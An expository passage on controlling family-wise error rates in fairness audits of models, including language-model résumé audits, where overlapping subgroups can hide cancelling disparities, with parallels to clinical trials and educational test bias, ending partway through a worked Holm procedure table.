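# Family-wise error control for overlapping groups in fairness audits when disparities cancel out

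## What a subgroup audit tests and what a family-wise guarantee promises

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model checks whether the model gives different results to different groups of people. Auditors check models that screen job applicants, score loan applications or predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and some laws now require these audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) explains that New York City's Local Law 144 requires a public report of how often an automated hiring tool selects each race and gender group, relative to the group it selects most often. A subgroup audit also looks at combinations of attributes, because a model can treat women and Black people each acceptably on average and still treat Black women badly.

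Any comparison can show a disparity by chance, so the more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely it is that at least one reported disparity does not exist. Researchers running clinical trials have the same problem when they test a treatment in several patient groups. They usually address it by controlling the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false finding across all the tests.

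### A small résumé audit

Suppose a firm uses a language model to decide which applicants for software and nursing jobs get a phone call. An auditor takes 1,000 résumés and submits each one twice, once under a name common among White Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans of the same gender. Nothing else changes, and the model answers yes or no. The résumés fall into four groups:

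| | Software jobs | Nursing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 200 | 300 |
| Black men | 300 | 200 |

Each entry in the table is a *cell*, one of the smallest, non-overlapping groups of test cases. A *slice* is any union of cells that the auditor tests. There are nine natural slices here: the four cells, Black women, Black men, software jobs, nursing jobs, and everybody. They overlap, so a Black woman's software résumé counts in four of them.

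The *reference group* is the group the auditor compares other groups against, here the White-named copies of the same résumés. The *disparity* is a group's average outcome minus its reference group's. If the model calls back 34% of the Black-named copies in a cell and 40% of the White-named ones, the disparity is −6 percentage points.

A cell's *share* of a slice is the fraction of the slice's cases that fall in that cell, in the population the audit is about (the firm's real applicants, in this case). If the 1,000 résumés mirror that population, software jobs have a 40% share of the slice of Black women and nursing jobs have 60%. A slice's disparity is then the share-weighted average of its cells' disparities:

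disparity of slice = Σ (share of cell × disparity of cell)

With disparities of −6 points in software and −1 in nursing, the overall disparity for Black women is 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × (−1) = −3 points. If the disparity in nursing were +4 points, the average would be zero even though both cells have a real disparity.

Auditors use different kinds of reference. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, define a disparity as a group's average minus a target, either a fixed number or the average over everyone. In their audit of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, they compared each group's false positive rate with the rate for all defendants. Each group is then partly compared with itself, and its disparity can change when other groups' results change.

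A few attributes can produce many slices. A slice fixes each attribute at one value or leaves it open, so two genders and two job types give 3 × 3 = 9 slices. Adding two age bands gives 8 cells and 27 slices. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These make 2,592 cells, and 14,040 slices when attributes can be left open.

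Each cell also has less data. In the résumé audit, if the model treats the two copies differently in 15% of pairs, the standard error of a cell's disparity is about 2.7 points with 200 pairs and 8.7 points with 20, so a true disparity of 6 points would be hard to distinguish from noise in the smaller cell. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes this as a resolution limit, where the uncertainty of each estimate comes to exceed the disparity as groups get finer.

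Although the example is invented, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses the same design. It tests each of fourteen language models on 24,024 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named applicants. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no detectable gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-named applicants. An auditor therefore can't assume which group a disparity will favour.

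### Null hypotheses and valid p-values

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the data might contradict. For a slice in the résumé audit, the simplest null is that the disparity is zero in the population. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null were true.

Suppose the model gives both copies the same answer for 170 of the 200 software résumés of Black women. In the other 30 pairs, it calls back only the White-named copy 21 times and only the Black-named copy 9 times. If the true disparity is zero and the pairs are independent, each of those 30 pairs is equally likely to favor either copy. The chance that 21 or more favor the White-named copy is then about 2.1%. This is the *one-sided* p-value, which counts only disparities against Black women as evidence. The *two-sided* p-value counts disparities in both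 directions and is twice as large, about 4.3%. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used, also relies only on pairs with differing answers.

A one-sided test is more sensitive to disparities in its chosen direction but cannot detect those in the other, so the auditor has to choose the direction before seeing the data. One-sided tests also suit a null hypothesis that allows a small disparity. For COMPAS, Cherian and Candès tested the null that a group's false positive rate exceeds the overall rate by no more than 5 percentage points.

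The choice of null also determines who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", whose null is that the model performs well enough for every group, with a "pessimist", whose null is that it fails some group. The difference matters most for small cells, because 20 résumés will seldom provide enough evidence to reject either null. Without that evidence, the optimist lets the model pass and the pessimist withholds approval. Failing to reject either null does not show that it is true.

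All of this depends on the p-value meaning what it should. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value *valid* if, under every distribution of the data that satisfies the null,

P(p-value ≤ a) ≤ a, for every a between 0 and 1.

A valid p-value falls below 5% at most 5% of the time under every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis of zero average disparity includes both models that ignore names entirely and models whose disparities cancel out. A test that is valid for the first kind of model may not be valid for the second.

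A more ordinary mistake, treating dependent results as independent, also makes a test invalid. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a language-model audit with 36 names, each tied to one gender and one origin. Repeated calls under the same name aren't independent evidence about gender, so the analysis groups results by name and in effect treats the 36 names as the sample. Gao and colleagues grouped their results by job posting, because each posting supplied four pairs, and found that this changed no main conclusion. Their correction doesn't account for the reuse of names from fixed lists, which matters if the conclusion is meant to hold for Black and White names in general.

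Another mistake is to choose the slice after seeing the results. If an auditor scans nine slices, picks the one with the widest gap and reports its p-value as if that slice had been chosen in advance, the p-value is not valid. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that once the data have influenced which hypothesis gets tested, small p-values occur more often under the null than the definition of a p-value allows.

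### Error rates for a family of tests

An auditor who reports all nine slices can also get a false finding by chance. Suppose every null is true and the tests are independent. Each test has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false finding, so the chance of at least one false finding among *m* tests is 1 − 0.95^*m*. That is 37% for 9 tests, 64% for 20 and 75% for 27.

These figures don't carry over to overlapping slices, because multiplying the probabilities is legitimate only for independent tests. The slice of Black women and the slice of software jobs share 200 résumés out of 500 each, so a chance run of refusals among those 200 moves both results. Luschei and Brannath (2026), in *Multiple type I error concepts for clinical trials with overlapping populations*, give the resulting correlation for trials that test one treatment throughout, with equally variable outcomes in every patient group:

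ρ = π₁₂ / √(π₁ π₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the fractions of the whole population in each group, and π₁₂ is the fraction in both. For the two résumé slices this gives 0.2 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Positive correlation of this kind makes false findings tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of having any. In the extreme case of twenty identical slices, the chance is 5% rather than 64%. Dependence can also raise the chance. Suppose the reference is the average over everyone, and women and men each make up half the cases. Women can then fall below the average only when men rise above it. Two one-sided 5% tests for unfavourable treatment can never both reject, so the chance of at least one false finding is the full 10%, slightly above the 9.75% for independent tests. An auditor who knows nothing about the dependence between twenty 5% tests of true nulls can be certain only that the chance is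 between 5% and 100%. Hemerik notes that it will usually still be too high, so a correction is still needed when groups overlap. However, a correction that ignores overlap, such as Bonferroni's division of the 5% by the number of tests, can be stricter than necessary.

Two quantities describe how often a whole set of tests goes wrong. Let *R* be the number of nulls the auditor rejects and *V* the number of those that are true.

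- The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is P(*V* ≥ 1), the probability of rejecting at least one true null.
- The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of *V*/*R*, counted as zero when *R* is zero. It is the expected proportion of rejections that are false.

An audit procedure that always flags twenty slices, two of them wrongly, has an FDR of 10% and an FWER of 100%. The FDR never exceeds the FWER, so limiting the FWER also limits the FDR. The two are equal when every null is true, because every rejection is then false and the proportion of false rejections is either zero or one. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this fact to check how often its procedures falsely flag anything.

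Which error rate an audit should limit depends on the harm a mistake would do. Cherian and Candès distinguish between flagging a group as having a disparity above a tolerance and certifying that a group's results are acceptable. They limit the FDR for flags and the FWER for certificates because they consider a false certificate more harmful. Limiting the FDR for flags seems reasonable when a flag only prompts a closer look, but it is harder to defend when a single flag could start a lawsuit or take a product off the market.

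Correcting for multiple comparisons can change an audit's verdict. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested how five language models treated applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. They planned 36 comparisons and controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. In the ratings, Black-named applicants had an advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That would have counted as a finding if it had been the only comparison, but none of the 36 was significant after correction. If there were no disparities, an uncorrected audit with 36 independent tests at the 5% level would still report at least one about 84% of the time.

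An FWER guarantee of 5% means that the procedure will produce false flags in at most 5% of repeated audits, counting those that flag nothing. It does not mean that each flag has a 95% chance of being right. If a model has no disparities, every flag it receives is false, even though at most one audit in twenty will produce any.

### Weak and strong control

A procedure has *weak* control of the FWER if the rate stays below its limit when every null is true. It has *strong* control if the rate stays below the limit no matter which nulls are true.

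A two-step procedure shows the gap between them. The auditor first runs one overall test of whether any of the nine slices has a disparity. If that test rejects at 5%, she flags every slice whose own p-value is below 5%. When no slice has a disparity, she can flag one only if the overall test wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the procedure provides at least weak control.

Now suppose the model treats Black women in software jobs very badly and everyone else evenly. The overall test correctly rejects nearly every time. Four slices contain the affected cell and have a real disparity. The other five have none, but the auditor now tests each of them at the 5% level with no further protection. Three of those five are cells that share no résumés, and those three alone bring the chance of at least one false flag to about 14%.

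An audit needs strong control because auditors rarely have grounds to believe that a model has no disparity anywhere. Once one disparity exists, weak control provides no guarantee for the remaining slices, where a firm, a regulator or a court will want to know whether a flag is real. Controlling the FDR isn't enough either, since it implies control of the FWER only when all the nulls are true. Strong control must hold for every mixture of true and false nulls, including models for which a slice's null is true only because opposite disparities inside it cancel.

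### The parallel with clinical trials

Trial statisticians have a closely matching problem. Some trials test a treatment in several patient populations at once, for instance populations defined by biomarkers, and a patient can belong to more than one. Luschei and Brannath (2025), in *Family-Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials with Overlapping Populations*, divide all patients into disjoint subpopulations and build each target population as a union of them. The treatment effect in a target population is the average of the effects in its subpopulations, weighted by how common each one is. The terms translate directly:

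| Résumé audit | Trial |
|---|---|
| Cell | Disjoint subpopulation |
| Slice | Target population |
| Share | Prevalence within the target population |
| Black name instead of White name | New treatment instead of control |
| Disparity | Treatment effect |

One of their illustrations uses data from a sepsis trial that compared a combination of two antibiotics with a single antibiotic. The biomarkers were high blood lactate and high C-reactive protein, and many patients with severe sepsis have both.

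Control of the FWER remains the most widely accepted standard in confirmatory trials, which are meant to settle whether a treatment works, according to Luschei and Brannath. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) addresses the related problem of trials that measure several outcomes. According to an FDA summary of that guidance, making many comparisons without adjustment leads to more false conclusions than intended, which is the same reason an auditor would give for adjusting.

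Some trial statisticians consider the FWER too strict when populations overlap, because a patient in only one population can suffer from only one of the possible errors. The population-wise error rate therefore averages the risk over patients, which permits a less strict significance threshold. Luschei and Brannath point out that adding one population to a study can then increase the risk for patients in another. In one of their examples, adding a third, unrelated population raises the average risk for patients in the first from 2.8% to 3.3%. A fairness audit that controlled this error rate would have the same problem, protecting one group less well because the auditor had decided to test another.

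Most audits differ from trials because they can't randomly assign what they study. A trial randomizes the treatment among patients who already have high lactate, so that treated and untreated patients otherwise differ only by chance. The résumé audit has the same structure, because the auditor assigns the names. The COMPAS audit, by contrast, compares defendants as the court records describe them, and nobody can rerun a case with the defendant's age or race changed and everything else in that person's life held fixed.

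Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first compared a model's ratings of 801 real applicants by race and gender, but could not determine whether the gaps they found came from the model or from differences in qualifications. They then made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and other details to signal different races and genders. The model gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and these differences can be read as effects of the signalled race and gender.

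A name audit also tests something narrower. Names are a weak signal of group membership, and Vohra and Ravikiran caution that they also hint at social class, which a name audit can't separate from race. A model that never saw a name would pass such an audit perfectly. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, language models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from the rest, and the gaps between groups hardly changed.

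## How disparities cancel and which claim of no disparity remains true

A name audit compares each résumé with a copy of itself, which keeps the arithmetic of slices simple. Both copies fall in the same cell, so within any slice the Black-named and White-named copies have the same mix of cells. Each set's average outcome is a share-weighted average over the cells, and subtracting one from the other gives the previous section's formula for a slice's disparity, known from here on as the weighted-average identity:

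d(S) = Σ w_c × d_c, with Σ w_c = 1

Here d(S) is the slice's disparity, and d_c and w_c are the disparity and share of cell c.

Suppose that a third of a firm's Black women applicants want nursing jobs (cell A) and two thirds want software jobs (cell B). The model calls back the Black-named copies 20 percentage points more often in cell A and 10 points less often in cell B. Then

d(S) = 1/3 × (+0.20) + 2/3 × (−0.10) = 0.

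Out of 300 such applicants, the 100 in nursing get 20 more callbacks than their White-named copies, and the 200 in software get 20 fewer. These are *cancelling disparities*. The callback rate differs by 20 percentage points in nursing and only 10 in software, but the two offset each other because the software cell has twice as many applicants.

Disparities would usually average to exactly zero only by coincidence, but an audit with a tolerance can pass a slice when they cancel approximately. If the auditor tolerates 5 points in either direction and cell B stays at −10, the slice passes for any disparity in cell A between +5 and +35 points. Cancellation also depends on each cell's share of applicants. With half the applicants in each cell, the slice would have a disparity of +5 points instead of zero, so a mistake about the shares can affect a test's error rate.

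The cases that count towards a share depend on the outcome. A false positive rate for reoffending is calculated only from defendants who did not reoffend, so each cell's share is the fraction of those defendants who are in that cell. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) states the identity for the whole table of correct and incorrect predictions: a slice's table is the share-weighted average of its cells' tables.

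The identity fails when the two sides of the comparison have different mixes of cells. Suppose a model calls back 60% of nursing applicants and 30% of software applicants, whatever their gender. If two thirds of the women but only one third of the men apply for nursing, the model calls back 50% of women and 40% of men, a 10-point gap even though neither cell has a disparity. *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) describes the same effect in exams and calls it signal interference. A question that disadvantages low-income test-takers can also look biased by race if race and income are correlated. An auditor can avoid this effect by weighting the reference group's cells by the slice's own shares. The disparities below assume this weighting.

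### Parity in every slice tested, disparity in every cell

Cancellation can occur in several overlapping slices at once. Take the résumé audit from the previous section, with its cells of 200 and 300 résumés, and suppose the disparities are these, in percentage points:

| | Software jobs | Nursing jobs | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +6 (200 résumés) | −4 (300 résumés) | 0 |
| Black men | −4 (300 résumés) | +6 (200 résumés) | 0 |
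| Women and men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who tested gender and job type separately would be testing four slices with no disparity, even though the name affects the callback rate in every cell.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the most extreme version. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, a classifier accepts all the Black men and White women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so neither gender nor race alone shows a disparity. They call this *fairness gerrymandering* and stress that it can be inadvertent. In their experiments, standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

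The number of independent patterns of this kind grows quickly with the number of attributes. With two yes-or-no attributes and four equal cells, parity in the single-attribute slices leaves only one possible pattern, +x, −x, −x, +x. Ten attributes make 1,024 cells, and parity in all twenty single-attribute slices places only 11 independent constraints on their disparities, which leaves 1,013 dimensions in which they can vary.

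The remedy in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* is to check a very large collection of groups, such as every combination of protected attributes. The collection can't include every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Some rule has to fix the groups without looking at the errors. For each group *g* in the collection, the definition then requires

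α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α(g) is the fraction of the population in the group, β(g) is the absolute gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. Each cell in the extreme example has α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, which gives 0.125. In a population of 1,000, that means 125 acceptances more or fewer than the overall rate would give the cell. The definition therefore limits how many decisions a disparity affects, relative to the whole population.

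Kearns and colleagues justify weighting by group size because nobody can estimate a rate accurately in a tiny group. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that this weighting fails to protect minorities. With γ = 0.005, for example, a group that makes up half the population can have a gap of at most 1 point, while a group that makes up 1% can have a gap of 50 points. More data would not help the smaller group, because the definition permits the gap. The definition also averages within each group before taking the absolute value, so disparities can still cancel inside the smallest groups in the collection.

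### Parity carries over from cells to slices but not back

If every cell has zero disparity, so does every slice, because a weighted average of zeros is zero. The same holds with a tolerance. A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages, so

|d(S)| ≤ the largest |d_c| among the cells in S.

If no cell exceeds 5 points, no slice does either. Yang and colleagues prove a more general version, for any measure of unfairness that is *quasiconvex*, meaning that its value at a weighted average never exceeds the largest of its values at the points averaged. (Their appendix uses the word "quasiconcave" in places, but the inequality in the proof is the quasiconvex one.)

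They also show that the converse fails, with an example that is less contrived than an all-or-nothing classifier. It has three independent yes-or-no attributes, each present in half the population, which makes eight equal cells. People with more of the attributes are more often qualified. The classifier selects people at these rates:

| Attributes present | Cells | Qualified | Selected | Gap from overall rate |
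|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 86.4% | 46.4% | −3.6 points |
| Two | 3 | 57.6% | 57.6% | +7.6 points |
| One | 3 | 38.4% | 38.4% | −11.6 points |
| None | 1 | 25.6% | 65.6% | +15.6 points |

People with a given attribute fall into four cells: one with all three attributes, two with that attribute and one other, and one with only that attribute. Their average selection rate is (46.4 + 57.6 + 57.6 + 38.4) / 4 = 50%. People without the attribute also average 50%, so all six single-attribute slices show exact parity. Slicing by pairs of attributes reveals only a little more. Each of those slices merges two cells and has a selection rate of 48% or 52%, so an auditor would see gaps of 2 points from the 50% average, while individual cells differ from it by up to 15.6 points.

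This classifier is the most accurate one that gives parity for each attribute separately. Its error, measured as the average gap between a cell's selection rate and its rate of qualified people, is 0.100. The most accurate classifier with parity in every cell selects 38.4% of each and has an error of 0.148. The first classifier has a lower error because its selection rate equals the rate of qualified people in the six mixed cells, and it makes the whole adjustment in the two extreme ones. As a result, it selects people from the most qualified cell less often than people from the least qualified. In a case like this, a developer who optimizes a model's accuracy subject to passing a slice-level audit will produce cancelling disparities even without intending to hide anything.

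Yang and colleagues note that the converse does hold when the auditor requires parity for every combination of attributes, because the cells are then among the slices. That helps only with attributes the audit records. If a model treats older and younger Black women in software differently and the auditor has no data on age, the cell's disparity is an average over both age groups and can hide the difference.

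Molina and Loiseau identify two conditions under which results for separate attributes determine results for cells. The attributes must be statistically independent both in the whole population and among the people who receive any given decision. Parity on each attribute then implies parity in every cell, so disparities can't cancel. The classifier that accepts only Black men and White women meets the first condition but not the second, because race predicts gender perfectly among the people it accepts. Molina and Loiseau add that real data almost never satisfy both conditions, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them to infer parity in the cells.

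### Three null hypotheses about one slice

The statement "there is no disparity among Black women" can mean three things. Let Yᵢ(Black) and Yᵢ(White) be the model's answers to résumé *i* with a Black-associated name and a White-associated name, respectively.

- The *average null* is that the share-weighted average disparity is zero: Σ w_c × d_c = 0. With a tolerance, it is that the average does not exceed the tolerance.
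- The *cell-wise null* is that no cell in the slice has a disparity: d_c = 0 for every cell c.
- The *sharp null* is that changing the name would alter no individual output: Yᵢ(Black) = Yᵢ(White) for every résumé *i*.

Many language models choose their answers partly at random, so identical prompts can get different answers. For such a model, the sharp null must be defined either with the randomness held fixed or in terms of each résumé's probability of a callback under the two names.

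*Counterfactual fairness*, a concept from the fairness literature, is closely related to the sharp null. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe it as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when a person's protected attribute changes "in a causally consistent way". If a person's race affected which school they went to, a causally consistent change of race might also change the school on their résumé, while a name audit leaves the school unchanged.

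The sharp null implies the cell-wise null, because if no output changes then no cell's average changes. The cell-wise null implies the average null by the weighted-average identity. Neither implication runs backwards. Suppose the name changes the answer for 30 of the 200 software résumés from Black women, 15 times in favour of each copy. The cell's disparity is zero, but the name decided 30 outcomes. In the example with disparities of +0.20 and −0.10, the average null is true while the cell-wise and sharp nulls are both false:

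| Null | In the +0.20/−0.10 example | What a correct rejection establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | True | The slice as a whole gets different results from its reference, at the stated shares |
| Cell-wise | False | At least one cell has a disparity, but not which cell or in which direction |
| Sharp | False | The name changes the output for at least one case |

A stronger null is easier to refute, but an auditor learns less from refuting it. Rejecting the average null (of zero disparity) also refutes the other two, because each of them implies it. If an auditor rejects only the sharp null, the other two could still be true. The auditor can then report that names affect some of the model's decisions, but not that the model disadvantages Black women.

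The same is true of one-sided claims. In the example, the model does not disfavour Black women on average, but the claim that it disfavours no cell of Black women is false because those in software get fewer callbacks.

The choice of null also determines what counts as a false finding. Suppose the auditor flags the slice of Black women in the example. If she was testing the average null, she has rejected a true hypothesis, and the flag counts towards the FWER, but if she was testing the cell-wise null, the flag is correct. A statement that an audit controls the FWER at 5% is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which null was tested.

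For a single cell, the average null and the cell-wise null are the same hypothesis, so testing one cell removes part of the ambiguity. The sharp null is still a stronger claim.

### Auditing averages and auditing cells

Some questions are about averages. A firm may want to know how many interviews Black women lose overall because of its screening model, which is the slice's disparity multiplied by the number of applicants in the slice. A regulator comparing firms may also prefer one figure per group to a table of a thousand cells.

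Averages also use more data. In the résumé audit, the standard error falls from 2.7 points for the 200 software résumés of Black women to about 1.7 points for all 500 in the slice. If the true disparity is −5 points in both cells, an uncorrected two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about four times in five in the slice, but less than half the time in the software cell. When disparities point the same way, an auditor who looks only at cells can miss a problem that the average would reveal.

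The shortage of data gets much worse with more attributes. Molina and Loiseau say there are typically 10 to 20 protected attributes, which means between 1,024 and about a million cells even if every attribute is yes-or-no. Some cells will probably be empty, and the acceptance rate of an empty cell is undefined. One workaround adds a small artificial count to each possible outcome in every cell. A cell without data then gets an even split between outcomes. It doesn't affect the comparison between the best-treated and worst-treated cells, so the audit misses it if it is actually the worst treated.

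The case for auditing cells is that people experience a model's decisions individually. A Black woman who is denied a software interview gains nothing when another Black woman gets a callback for a nursing job. The average also depends on the mix of applicants, which can change even if the model doesn't. If the firm stopped hiring nurses, the slice's disparity would go from zero to −10 points.

Against this, Molina and Loiseau raise the possibility that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is still "fair to an extent", and that a firm might compensate the few people affected. They propose a compromise that limits how often large gaps occur. A decision is picked at random, and two groups are drawn in proportion to how common they are among people who receive that decision. The probability that the model's treatment of the two groups differs by more than a threshold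 ε must be at most δ. Opposite gaps can't cancel because the size of each gap is taken before they are combined, but the test can still overlook a group that is rare enough.

The argument from harm is about what an auditor should look for, whereas the argument from data is about what she can find out. A shortage of data is therefore a reason to collect more, not to treat the average as the answer. Collecting more is relatively easy in a name audit, where the auditor can submit extra résumés for the small cells and then weight the results back to the population's shares. Where she can't get more data, she can still report the average if she presents it as a finding about the average.

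### Opposite biases in educational tests

Developers of educational tests faced the same problem decades before anyone audited language models. They check each question, or *item*, for *differential item functioning* (DIF), in which test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering correctly depending on their group. Items correspond to cells, and the total score corresponds to a slice. If one item favours girls and another favours boys by the same amount, the biases cancel in the total.

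Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, developed a test for bias in a whole set of items, later known as SIBTEST. It divides the exam into items that the developer trusts to measure only the intended ability and items under suspicion. Test-takers with the same score *k* on the trusted items count as equally able. At each score, the procedure takes the reference group's average on the suspect items, Y_R(k), and subtracts the average of the group that the bias might harm, Y_F(k). It then averages these differences:

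estimated bias = Σ p_k × (Y_R(k) − Y_F(k))

The weight p_k is the fraction of test-takers with score *k*. Equal scores don't guarantee equal ability when one group is more able overall, so the test includes a further correction. The null hypothesis is that the weighted average is zero, so this is a test of an average null.

Biases can cancel in this formula in two ways. Opposite biases in different items cancel when the procedure adds up the suspect items. A bias that favours one group among weaker test-takers and the other among stronger ones cancels in the average over scores. Shealy and Stout call a bias *unidirectional* if it works against the same group at every level of ability, and they designed their test for that case. Their simulations also introduced bias in one direction only, so good results there are weak evidence of how well the test performs when biases cancel. *A New Procedure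 for Detection of Crossing DIF* (Li and Stout, 1996) later introduced a version for items whose bias changes sign with ability. A résumé model would show the same pattern if it favoured Black-named copies of strong résumés and disfavoured Black-named copies of weak ones.

Shealy and Stout had a good reason to add items together. Mathematics problems that require sophisticated English might each put non-native speakers at a slight disadvantage, too small to detect item by item, especially after a correction for multiple comparisons. Together they could bias the whole test. This is called *amplification*, and it corresponds to the slice in which both cells have a disparity of −5 points. Amplification and cancellation both result from adding signed biases. Hunter's dissertation on test-level bias cites Nandakumar (1993) among the work establishing that this bias is the sum of the item biases.

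Whether a researcher sees cancellation depends on the measure. *Differential Item Functioning Amplification and Cancellation in a Reading Test* (Bao, Dayton and Hendrickson, 2009) examines groups of items that share a reading passage. One of its measures adds up the signed gap between two groups' chances of a correct answer across all levels of ability, so opposite gaps offset each other. Another squares the gap before adding, which prevents this.

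*Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* reports that men with diabetes were less likely than equally depressed women to say they had been crying, with scores on that item differing by up to 0.46 points. Two other items had smaller gender differences. Across the whole scale, the positive and negative biases cancelled, so the expected total scores of men and women hardly differed.

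DIF checks have also had a form of fairness gerrymandering, because developers traditionally examined gender, race and income one at a time. In *An Intersectional Approach*, Russell and Kaplan (2021) proposed flagging items by combinations of these attributes instead. An and Kim cite several later studies in which checking combinations revealed biased items that the traditional checks had missed. *A Novel Method for Detecting Intersectional DIF* (2025) explains that this can happen because the effect on people with several attributes need not be the sum of the effects of each attribute. In the table of +6 and −4 disparities above, the separate effects of gender and job type are zero, and the whole disparity comes from their combination.

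Test developers don't always consider cancellation a problem. Bao and colleagues, following earlier work by Wainer, argue that a set of items whose biases cancel can be a "perfectly acceptable" unit for building a test. This is plausible because the same person answers all the items. A girl who loses half a point on one question and gains it back on the next still gets the score she should have had, and usually only the score matters.

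The argument doesn't work when the gains and losses go to different people. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* makes this distinction in its measures. One lets biases cancel across items and people, another allows no cancellation, and a third lets biases cancel across the items one person answers but not between people. The study treats the third as the true effect on observed scores. In the résumé audit, cells A and B contain different applicants, so by that standard +0.20 and −0.10 would not cancel. A language model that one person uses for many tasks is closer to the exam, but better help with code does little to make up for worse medical advice.

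## Bonferroni, Holm, closed testing and max-T on overlapping slices

An auditor usually tests her chosen null hypothesis in many slices at once, so she needs a procedure that limits the FWER across all of them. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections need only a valid p-value for each slice. Closed testing can also use logical connections between the nulls. For example, two disjoint slices with no disparity can't combine into a slice that has one. Max-T procedures use the correlation between slices that share cases.

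### The Bonferroni correction

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate α by the number of tests, *m*. The auditor flags a slice only if its p-value is at most α/*m*, which is about 0.56% for nine slices and α = 5%.

The proof uses the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose *m*₀ of the *m* nulls are true. A false finding requires a p-value of at most α/*m* for at least one of them, so

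FWER ≤ Σ P(p-value ≤ α/*m*) ≤ *m*₀ × α/*m* ≤ α

where the sum runs over the true nulls. The first step is the union bound, the second is the definition of a valid p-value, and the third holds because *m*₀ can't exceed *m*. The argument works whichever nulls are true, so the control is strong.

This proof doesn't require independence, so Bonferroni's guarantee holds even when slices overlap. The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, and the union bound drops the last term. If overlapping slices tend to produce false findings together, that term is larger and the true error rate is further below 5%, which makes Bonferroni stricter than it needs to be.

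Bonferroni doesn't require independent tests, because the union bound limits the FWER to at most *m*α under any dependence when each of *m* tests is run at level α. People often claim otherwise. An and Kim, for example, write that corrections such as Bonferroni require independent tests, or at least an allowance for the dependence between them. The mistake is easy to make because the FWER of *m* independent tests of true nulls, 1 − (1 − α)^*m*, is close to *m*α when α is small, so dividing α by *m* looks like a correction derived from independence. In its guidance on trials with several outcomes, the FDA describes Bonferroni and Holm as "assumption-free" because they work under any correlation structure. That slightly overstates the case, since the p-values still have to be valid.

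Šidák's correction, unlike Bonferroni's, relies on an assumption about dependence. It solves the formula for independent tests exactly and uses the limit 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*), which is 0.568% for nine slices instead of 0.556%. In the first section's comparison of women and men with the average over everyone, the two one-sided tests can never both reject, so their error probabilities add up. The FWER is exactly 5% at Bonferroni's limit of 2.5% each and 5.06% at Šidák's 2.53%. The excess is trivial, but the example shows that an auditor who knows nothing about the dependence can't safely relax Bonferroni's limit for all the slices. Goeman and Solari (2010) explain in *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* that Bonferroni in effect assumes the worst case, in which false findings never coincide.

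The auditor doesn't have to divide the 5% equally. If she has received complaints about one slice, she could test it at 2% and divide the other 3% among the remaining eight. The proof still holds as long as she sets these limits before seeing the results, because they add up to 5%.

### Holm's procedure

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to flag more slices under the same assumptions. The auditor proceeds as follows:

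1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*. If it is larger, stop and flag nothing.
3. Otherwise flag that slice, then compare the next p-value with α/(*m* − 1), the one after with α/(*m* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and flag none of the remaining slices.

Suppose that in the résumé audit the model gives only one of the two copies a callback in 150 of the 1,000 pairs. The table counts these pairs. The two-sided p-values come from the binomial calculation in the first section.

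| Slice | White-named copy only | Black-named copy only | Disparity (points) | p-value | Holm's limit | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software jobs | 53 | 22 | −6.2 | 0.00045 | 0.0056 | Yes |
| Everybody | 95 | 55 | −4.0 | 0.0014 | 0.0063 | Yes |
| Black men, software | 32 | 13 | −6.3 | 0.0066 | 0.0071 | Yes |
| Black men | 48 | 27 | −4.2 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | No |
| Black women | 47 | 28 | −3.8 | 0.037 | – | No |
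| Black women, software | 21 | 9 | −6.0 | 0.043 | – | No |
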